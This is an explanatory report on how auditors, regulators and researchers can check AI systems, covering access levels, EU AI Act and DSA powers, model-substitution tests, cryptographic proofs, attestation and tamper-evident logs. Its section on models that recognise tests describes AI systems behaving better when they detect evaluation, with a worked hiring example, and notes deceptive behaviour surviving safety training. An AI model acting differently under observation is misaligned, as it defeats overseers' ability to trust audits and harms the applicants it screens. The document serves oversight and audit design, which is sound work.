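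The scheme's weakness is that it combines several kinds of access into one number. Judging by the results of Goyal and colleagues, an AAL-1 auditor with unlimited queries could measure a gap in pass rates better than an AAL-2 auditor with few queries. An audit report should therefore state the number of queries and the access to internals as well as the level.

No audit at AAL-2 or above appears to have been published by early December 2026, although a company could have commissioned one privately. The investigation at OpenAI was shorter than even an AAL-1 audit is meant to be. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Such access could reach AAL-2 or higher if it lasted long enough and covered enough of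 the company.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an existing voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

Leaving out people may be the most serious of these omissions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none. A developer at the screening provider could explain in five minutes why version 3.1 replaced version 3.0, which an auditor might not learn from a week of searching the files.

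If a company refuses access, the auditor can treat the refusal as an audit result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-point scale on which the lowest rating means that access was inadequate. A system that the auditor could examine but that fell short of basic industry expectations is rated higher. The whole system gets the lowest rating if the auditor can't rate even one part of the assessment for lack of access.

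This removes the incentive to hide bad evidence, but it could give the same rating to a provider that lost one set of test results and to one that refused to cooperate at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more flexible rule, borrowed from financial auditing. Auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and the company could take the dispute to arbitration.

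### What EU regulators can demand

On paper, European regulators can demand much of the access that private auditors have to negotiate. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can examine a high-risk system's documentation and data, remotely where appropriate. Only if those checks prove insufficient can they request the source code, and they must give reasons.

An authority investigating the screening system would therefore start with outside-the-box access. The training data might reveal the company that rarely hired anyone over 50. The source code might reveal little, because the program that runs a model can be short and most of what the model has learned is in its weights, which Article 74 does not mention by name.

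Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for questions about pass rates, but it is not an argument against access to weights or training data. Article 74 also does not specify how many test applications an authority may run, although that number can decide the result.

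The AI Office has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the language model the screening provider might rent. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the developer complies if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

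Two regulators could therefore handle the hiring complaint, a national one for the screening system and the AI Office for the model underneath it. Both would need skilled staff to use their powers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

### Giving access without losing secrets

Companies can have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and internal documents may contain trade secrets or personal data. But under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", auditors can run any computation they like on a model, including ones that use its internals, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

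Such an interface needs careful design because its answers can reveal the model's weights. Suppose an auditor enters two numbers, and a tool multiplies each by a different secret weight and returns the sum. Entering 1 and 0 gives the first weight, and entering 0 and 1 gives the second. Real models have billions of weights, but some internal results could allow a similar reconstruction. A developer may therefore have good reason to refuse a particular request, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling such disputes.

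Alternatively, the provider could give the auditor a mock model and invented CVs. The auditor would use them to write tests, and the provider would run those tests on the real system and return the results. The auditor would then need a way to verify that the results came from running the tests on the real system.

Brundage and colleagues describe secure environments that prevent the company's secrets from leaking and hide the auditor's tests from the company. A tool called PySyft has supported such evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas inside computer chips. So far, these evaluations have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

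For the most sensitive material, auditors can work at the company's offices, on its devices and under a confidentiality agreement. A company might, for example, let only two members of an audit team read a document, and only on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also argue that a company's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass its secrets to competitors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

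Some security measures would weaken the audit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), AI companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees watch evaluators work. This might prevent leaks, but it would show the company which tests to prepare for, and staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. That seems less harmful to the audit itself, though it would leave fewer of an already small number of experts available for each audit.

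Companies can also disclose information in stages. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists tiered access, secure rooms and limits on time and query rates among the options for a company's own auditors. It divides the information into structural, procedural, operational and technical types, which could serve as the stages. An auditor of the screening provider might start with the safety policy, then read internal reports, then interview staff and read incident records, and request logs and code only if questions remained. The AI Act sets similar conditions for access to source code. Staging limits how much the company discloses, but it also gives the company time to prepare for each request, so an auditor who suspects concealment may need to skip stages.

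When material is too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditor. But the summary might leave out something important. Suppose the provider holds 2,000 internal messages about version 3.1 and gives the auditor a summary that doesn't mention age. To check it, the auditor could ask to read 50 randomly chosen messages on site. If 100 of the 2,000 discussed a problem with older applicants, the sample would include at least one of them more than 90% of the time. If only five did, the chance would be about 12%, even though those five could be the only evidence of the problem.

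## How can an auditor know that the system and records examined are the real ones?

An auditor with full access can still examine the wrong system. The screening model used on applicants may be a later version than the audited one, follow different hidden instructions, or lack a filter that the audited one had. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

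Many of these differences have innocent causes. Providers release updates, and users change their behaviour. A busy service may also send some requests to another version of the model to spread the load (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). A provider may quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. Other differences are deliberate. A company can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it sells. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for everyone else.

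Auditors can deal with honest changes by writing expiry conditions into their reports. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop holding. The screening audit might cover version 3.1 with a particular set of instructions and a cut-off of 70, so a new cut-off would end its validity. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes how makers of AI medical devices in the US can agree with the regulator in advance which changes they may make freely and which require another review. Such an arrangement would avoid a fresh audit after every small fix. Both ideas rely on the company to report its changes, which a company that swaps models on purpose will not do.

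### Does the public service behave like the audited model?

If the audited model always gives the same CV the same score, the auditor can keep the scores of 500 CVs and later submit the same CVs through the retailer's ordinary application form. A single different score shows that something has changed. Language models are harder to check because they choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues switched this randomness off and sent 100 requests to several commercial services. The answers still never exactly matched those the same models gave on the researchers' own computers, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

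An auditor therefore has to compare the two sets of answers as a whole. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set out a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the audited model and to the public service. The auditor then measures how alike any two answers to a prompt are, for example by the share of positions at which they contain the same token, and calculates

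distance = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

If one model wrote both sets, answers from different sets resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose the screening provider's audited model and its public service each write notes on the same CVs. On average, two notes from the audited model match at 30% of positions, two from the public service at 34%, and a pair with one from each at 26%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.12.

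Chance alone could produce some distance, so the auditor shuffles all the notes, splits them into two new sets and calculates the distance again. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 0.12 or more, p is about 0.004, and the auditor can reject the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven services differed from Meta's version, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could not show why a service differed, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect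 the answers.

Such tests have since become cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sends a model five simple prompts 50 times each, such as a request to pick a number at random. The most frequent answers differ from model to model. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For the four models the paper examined most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

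The test also raised alarms when only the settings had changed. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly, it flagged one unchanged model in at least 99% of audits. An auditor of the screening system might welcome this, because the audit also covered hidden instructions. But the alarm doesn't show that anyone has swapped the model, so the auditor still has to ask the provider what changed.

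In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models without the developers' permission. They checked eight models at each of three resellers, and 11 of these 24 services gave answers that pointed to a different model from the one advertised. When they ran the same method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a substitute. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 services running the advertised models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are a poor explanation for the 11 mismatches. The result applies to these resellers, not to services that the developers run.

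One finding suggests that confirming a model's name is not enough. At all three resellers, the method matched the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash to that name, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but a patient who relied on the answers would care more about their accuracy than about which weights produced them.

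Passing one of these tests is weaker evidence than failing it, because a test can miss a substituted model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test by Gao and colleagues, it missed almost 19% of known substitutes. Cai and colleagues found that the same test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model. All these tests also need a trustworthy copy of the audited model for comparison, and they cover only the requests the auditor sends.

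### Committing to a model and proving its use

Cryptography can commit the provider to one model without revealing the model. During the audit, the provider computes a short code, called a commitment, from the model's weights and a secret random number. The provider cannot later find other weights that produce the same code, and the auditor cannot work out the weights from the code. An auditor with white-box access can recompute the code to confirm that it was computed from the model being examined.

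The commitment fixes which weights the provider means by "version 3.1", but it doesn't show that the provider uses them. The provider needs to compute the commitment only once per version. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a developer trained a model, reports that this takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model it covers, which has 13 billion. If the time kept rising in proportion, a model with a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half.

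The provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model produced a particular output without revealing anything else. Suppose the authority asks about application 4471. The provider runs the committed model on the stored CV and computes a proof that the result is 62. The authority checks the proof against the CV, the score and the commitment from the audit. Checking the commitment matters because a valid proof could be about a different model. *NanoZK* (2026) therefore requires the verifier to compare the commitment with the model's announced identity.

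A short proof can cover billions of calculations because the verifier tests random combinations of them. Suppose a provider claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 6 = 31. The verifier picks two random multipliers, say 7 and 2. The correct combination is 7 × 12 + 2 × 30 = 144, but the provider's figures give 146. The provider can't make its errors cancel out, because it must commit to the figures before it learns the multipliers. Real systems do this for vast numbers of equations at once, in a form that lets the verifier check the result without seeing the model's weights.

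The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proof:

- *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports average times of 104 to 526 seconds for three sizes of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text and an ordinary processor.
- Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for an earlier system, zkLLM, on models with up to 13 billion parameters.
- *Sable* (2026) needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly thanks to better hardware. At this rate, 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 24 seconds, but the proofs do not yet hide the weights.
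- *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches 70 billion parameters by proving only a random sample of the model's layers, and its largest result comes from a single run.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) points out a difficulty besides speed: several of these systems prove a statement about a whole-number imitation of the model, whereas the commercial service uses rounded decimals. The two can diverge on long texts, and then an honest provider cannot prove its own output. Song's system uses the service's actual arithmetic. Its commitment also covers the hidden instructions, so a provider could not secretly change those either. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, though checking it takes a fraction of a second. Song has not yet completed the formal argument that this version of the proof reveals nothing.

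Song's proofs also check only a sample of the computation, which saves work. With the default settings, they guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated text, breaks the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proofs take too much computation to produce one for every message a popular chatbot sends, but they are feasible for hiring. The retailer receives 1,250 applications a month. At 15 minutes each, proofs for all of them would occupy one machine for about 313 hours, less than half the month. The authority could also ask for proofs of a few decisions chosen at random afterwards. If another model had produced 10% of the scores, a random sample of 50 decisions would include at least one of those scores more than 99% of the time, and the provider would be unable to produce a valid proof for it.

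Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs much less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate number in a calculation. The verifier picks one number in the output and recalculates it from the numbers that fed into it, then does the same for one of those, and so on back to the input. The check takes milliseconds. It is designed to catch a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, so it might miss a slightly altered version. It also reveals some of the provider's numbers. It worked in experiments on an image classifier and on a language model with 7 billion parameters.

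Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. For application 4471, it would show that version 3.1 gave a score of 62 to the text it received. It would not show that the extractor had dropped the second page unless it also covered the extractor, and it would not show that the score was fair.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors support attestation, a way to check which software they are running. A protected area of the chip loads the program and the weights and computes a code from them. The chip then signs the code with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who recorded the code during the audit can request a new signed one at any time and compare the two.

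Attestation adds far less overhead than a proof. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on one Nvidia H100 chip running a model with 8 billion parameters. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With a single request, it produced 15% less text per second. Frontier models run on many chips at once, and these figures don't show how much attestation would slow them.

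Auditors who use attestation trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Song warns that someone could steal the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software could have flaws, or the protected area could leak information. Song adds that the scheme doesn't cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. The auditor must also know which software a code stands for, which is hard if the software is secret, and must confirm that the applicants' CVs went to the attested machine and not to another one.

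Attestation is still better evidence than a receipt signed by the provider because, as Song observes, such a receipt is only a statement by the party whose honesty is in doubt.

### A log that resists rewriting

The answers to the authority's questions about application 4471 also depend on the log, which the provider could have edited. A hash chain makes edits visible. The software computes a short code for each entry from the entry and the previous code. Real systems use functions for which nobody can find two entries with the same code. This example uses simple arithmetic instead: each code is the last three digits of 7 × the previous code + the score, with zero as the previous code for the first entry.

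| Application | Score | Code | Code if someone changes 62 to 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4470 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 4471 | 62 | 7 × 81 + 62 = 629 | 7 × 81 + 72 = 639 |
| 4472 | 74 | 7 × 629 + 74 = 4477, so 477 | 7 × 639 + 74 = 4547, so 547 |

If someone changes the score of 4471 but not the codes, the stored code 629 no longer matches the entry. If they also correct that code, the next code no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

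Someone who controls the whole machine can recalculate every code and produce a consistent false log, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest code. If the provider had sent 477 to the authority that evening, the authority could tell that a log ending in 547 had been rewritten. Zhang admits that the prototype for recording agents' actions on personal computers protects the log from the agents, but not from a person with full control of the machine. Auditors should also compare the codes they receive, because a dishonest company could show each of them a different log.

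To check one entry in a chain of 10,000, an auditor may have to recalculate thousands of codes. Zhang uses a Merkle tree. The software combines the codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code remains. The auditor can then check an entry with only the 14 codes beside the entry's path to that final code, which total 448 bytes. The prototype recorded about 400 actions per second, which is ample for one person's computer or for the retailer's hiring.

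A chain shows only that nobody has changed the log since the outsider received the code. It cannot show that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the software recorded every event. If the screening system never logged a rejected application, every code would still match.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an audit could mislead even though the provider runs the audited weights, proves each output and keeps an accurate log. The commitment would still match and every proof would be valid, because the same model produced both kinds of behaviour.

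Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. Such changes were small on average in the Transluce experiment, but even an imperfect ability to recognise tests can change an audit's result. Rost also cites work showing that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training.

Suppose the screening model always passes 30% of younger applicants. It passes 28% of older applicants when it takes an application for a test and 20% when it doesn't, and it correctly identifies whether an application is a test 80% of the time, both in the audit and in real use. It then passes 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 20% = 26.4% of older applicants in the audit and 0.2 × 28% + 0.8 × 20% = 21.6% in real use. The ratio to the younger group's pass rate is 0.88 in the audit and 0.72 in real use, so the model meets the four-fifths rule only during the audit.

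The auditor needs to compare the test results with records of real decisions, because more tests of the same kind would only measure the 26.4% more precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 26.4% and 21.6%, the auditor would need about 1,240 older applicants in the tests and the same number in the records. The retailer receives about 250 older applicants a month, so this would take about five months of logs. Any difference might also arise because real applicants differ from invented ones.

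Auditors can avoid revealing a test to the model by replaying real cases. A model can detect a test only from its input, such as an odd CV or an unusual instruction. If the auditor runs the committed model on a real CV with exactly the original instructions, nothing in the input reveals the test. The auditor can then repeat the run with a different graduation year. This method requires the log, the original CV and instructions, and evidence that nobody has altered them.

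The method works less well for agents, because an agent's surroundings react to what it does. An auditor who replays the licence check can reuse the register's stored reply, but if the agent searches for a different name this time, the auditor has to invent a reply, and the agent may detect that it is fake. Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the agent did not recognise one.

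### Does disclosure fail when the system responds to it?

Rost argues that disclosure does not work as a regulatory tool when a system detects oversight and changes its behaviour in response. An evaluator could have the weights and the full training records and still be unable to predict what the model will do in use. Rost accepts that forced publication is enough for a simple secret formula such as COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

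Rost describes a related case in which a company writes the safety standards for its own models, runs the tests and interprets the results. More disclosure cannot fix this either, because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on what it discloses.

The argument rests on six examples of governance, from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, all rated by Rost alone. The most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest oversight, so the sample cannot show whether capability or weak oversight causes the trouble. Rost acknowledges both limits and offers the conclusions as hypotheses.

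The argument is strongest against one-off tests and weaker against other kinds of disclosure. Disclosing a model's weights or its past decisions does not change them. If the auditor finds that version 3.1 passed 20% of older applicants in real use, it doesn't matter whether the model would have detected a test. Rost also points out that a regulator can order a company to switch off a system without understanding how it works. The record of real decisions might be enough to justify such an order.

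However, evidence from real use arrives only after the system has affected people. A regulator may accept a few months of monitored use for a hiring system, because the employer can reconsider an unfair rejection. But nobody would wait for real cases to find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. For risks like that, evaluators have to rely on tests. The model may recognise them as tests, so they need to resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

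## Can researchers and the public observe AI systems from outside?

The company that runs an AI system holds most records of what the system did in real use. Outsiders can ask for those records, use what the company makes public, or gather their own evidence. Most experience with outside observation comes from social media and search engines, where AI systems rank the posts, results and advertisements that people see.

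### Six ways to observe a platform

A company can agree to work with selected researchers. For the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run experiments with Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, replacing some users' ranked feed with a chronological one for three months did not significantly change their political polarisation. The academics could not have changed the feeds without Meta's help. But only Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the experiment may not show how the ordinary feed affects people.

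People can use a public interface without such an agreement. For example, anyone can search Facebook's library of advertisements, but Meta decides what it contains. For political advertisements, the library gives only a range for the amount spent.

Developer interfaces let researchers' programs download posts in bulk, but companies can withdraw this access. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, according to Boutopoulou (2026) in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, complain of problems with interfaces that remain, including high fees at X and gaps and bugs in TikTok's research interface.

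Researchers can scrape a company's site without its cooperation, though doing so can bring legal trouble. Inside Airbnb, an independent project, copies Airbnb's public listings to study how short-term rentals affect housing. The listings do not show bookings, so the project has to use the number of reviews to estimate how often people rent each flat.

Volunteers can give researchers copies of what they see, including personalised material that a scraper cannot reach. The New York University plugin that drew a legal threat from Facebook worked this way and captured targeting information that Facebook's ad library left out. But volunteers are self-selected, and people who install a plugin to study political advertising are probably more interested in politics than most users.

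Researchers can also query a system repeatedly and compare the answers. In September 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch searched Google for information about the German government. Several AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Later tests produced fewer summaries on political topics. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* admits that the group could not tell whether its complaint to a regulator had caused the change. Its searches also could not show how many people had read the wrong answer, or how many still clicked through to a news site. Only Google has those numbers, so AlgorithmWatch applied for them under the DSA.

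### How a vetted researcher gets non-public data

Article 40 of the DSA obliges very large platforms and search engines to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission set out the details in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation it adopted in 2025. Researchers could first apply in late October 2025, 20 months later than AlgorithmWatch had expected to apply.

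Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. If not, they apply through an online portal to a digital services coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. They can choose the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the platform is established, but only the platform's coordinator can decide. If they apply to their own coordinator instead, it adds an initial assessment and passes the application on, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*.

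For most platforms this means Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) shows that the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was the deciding authority for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Its guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, summarises seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
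- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need these data, for this length of time
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

If the applicants meet all seven, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request, for instance because it does not have the data or access would expose trade secrets. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by an Irish law firm, lists the remaining steps: possible mediation, contracts, access, and monitoring of the researchers, who can lose access at any time.

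Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an application that failed. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably return, and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish coordinator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions.

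One of the five was their status as researchers. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had submitted the proof in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. They had also written the application like a grant proposal, and only later understood that it starts a legal procedure under Irish law. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept the heavy burden of proof because the data can be very sensitive. But the burden favours large universities that have such staff, and a trade union or a newspaper would need an academic partner to apply at all.

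*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 applications by May 2026 but had not obtained any data. That month, the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study AI Overviews. If so, it was among the first to obtain access, but its own announcement, from the week the rules took effect, reports only an application.

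Approved researchers may still disagree with the platform about what they are entitled to, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets. By choosing the datasets in advance, platforms also determine many of the questions researchers can study. Researchers can use such datasets to count views, for example, but not to read the moderation guidelines, as the TikTok team wanted to do.

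### Public data and the case against X

Article 40(12) has a simpler procedure for data already publicly accessible on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company and can work for a non-profit organisation instead of a university, but they must still study systemic risks.

The Commission enforced this rule against X on 5 December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the decision covered a deceptive blue checkmark, an inadequate advertising repository and obstacles to research. X's terms of service prohibited researchers from scraping public data, and its own access procedure created further hurdles. The Commission therefore did not accept that a platform can ban independent collection if it offers its own official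 channel.

The decision has been slow to change anything for researchers. X had 90 working days to fix the repository and researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026 and gave it six months to carry the plan out. Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027, 13 months after the fine. X, its affiliate X.AI Holdings and its owner, Elon Musk, have each challenged the decision in court, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

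In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Its latest steps against Meta concern other duties. On 30 November 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Its preliminary findings of 3 December, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), are about scam advertisements.

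### Advertising repositories and the moderation database

The DSA also requires platforms to publish some data without anyone having to apply for it. Under Article 39, very large platforms and search engines that carry advertisements must keep each one in a searchable public archive until a year after it last appeared. Each entry must include the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria for choosing its audience.

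In the retailer example, researchers noticed in September that fewer people over 50 were applying for jobs, but they could not tell why. If the retailer advertised on a designated service such as LinkedIn, the archive would show whether the retailer changed the wording in March and whether it directed the advertisement at people under 35.

However, the archive might not show a gap that the platform's own software produced. Suppose the retailer set no age limit, but the platform's delivery system showed the advertisement mostly to younger users because they click on such advertisements more often. The entry would correctly record no targeting by age. It would give the number of people reached, but Article 39 requires a breakdown only for the groups that the advertiser targeted. Researchers would need non-public data under Article 40 to see who received the advertisement.

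Advertisers' names can be commercially sensitive, and companies have gone to court to delay their duty to publish information about their advertisers. Amazon won a delay at first, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it. Pornhub and XVideos later failed to obtain similar delays.

The moderation database collects the statements of reasons that platforms must send to users whose content they restrict. Platforms send the Commission a copy of each statement without personal data. Each entry includes the type of restriction, its legal or contractual ground, the countries where it applies, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

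*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms. Software had made the vast majority of the decisions, and platforms usually applied them across the EU instead of country by country. Automated decisions also tended to be faster. No one could have established this from the platforms' separate reports, because they did not describe individual decisions in a common format.

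But Papaevangelou and Votta also found that the database lacks information about language. A filter might wrongly remove twice as many posts in Maltese as in English, and nobody could discover this from the entries. A language field would help show which languages have frequent removals, but not whether those removals are wrong.

Platforms also write their own entries in the database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records from its first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. Many records were inconsistent, and X's were the worst. A researcher who counts automated decisions therefore relies on each platform's choice of what to call automated. Cross-checking can reveal that a company's two accounts conflict, but not which one is true.

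### How far does the DSA reach AI systems?

Recommender systems, moderation filters and ad delivery software are AI systems, and the DSA covers them when a very large platform uses them. It also covers Google's AI Overviews, because Google Search is a designated search engine. It does not cover the retailer's screening system, although that system may affect an applicant's life more than any feed does.

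Chatbots fit awkwardly into the DSA, which has no separate category for very large AI services, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). By October 2025, ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), the remaining question was whether a service that composes an answer is a search engine, as one that returns a list of links clearly is. The Commission decided that ChatGPT was a search engine when it designated the service on 31 August 2026. This brought the number of designated services to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

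The designation has not yet given outsiders any data. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. After that, vetted researchers will be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT, and OpenAI will have to publish an archive of ChatGPT's advertisements.

It is less clear how much access researchers will have to data on ChatGPT. Many people use it without searching the web, for instance to rewrite a CV or talk about a divorce. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has not designated the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks as a "related system". If the Commission agrees, researchers could request data on conversations that involve no search.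 If it does not, the DSA may cover a request to find a clinic but not a request to interpret symptoms.

Public data will probably help researchers less with ChatGPT than with social media. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On X, publicly accessible data includes millions of posts by other people. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, so researchers can mostly see only the answers to their own questions. A right to collect those answers automatically would still be useful, because researchers could repeat the same questions after every update.

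### Observing private conversations

The trade union could test whether a popular chatbot gives older jobseekers worse advice by asking it the same question 200 times as a 35-year-old and 200 times as a 60-year-old, then comparing the replies. This would show how the chatbot treats invented users who state their age, but not how many real users ask for such advice, what they reveal about themselves or what they do afterwards.

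The simplest data on real use are user totals. The DSA already requires online platforms and search engines to publish their number of EU users, which is how the public knows that ChatGPT's search users rose from 120.4 million to 159.1 million in less than a year. These totals show how many people a fault might affect, but not what users asked.

Companies can publish more without letting anyone read the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to classify a sample of more than a million conversations, after removing personal details. It found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Anthropic's system, Clio, has a model summarise each conversation, groups similar summaries, and discards groups that are too small before an analyst sees the results. Anthropic has used it for reports on how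 people work with Claude in 2025 and 2026.

Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it can hide rare problems. If a company reported only topics that at least 1,000 users had raised, bad advice to 400 older jobseekers would not appear. The company also chooses the categories, and one for "job applications" would include the union's cases without showing whether the advice was good.

Some company figures do concern harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Only OpenAI could have produced this estimate, and outsiders had no way to check it. They would need to know how often its software wrongly flagged ordinary conversations, because even a small error rate can distort an estimate of a rare event. If the software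 wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the other users, that would add almost 800,000 people to the estimate.

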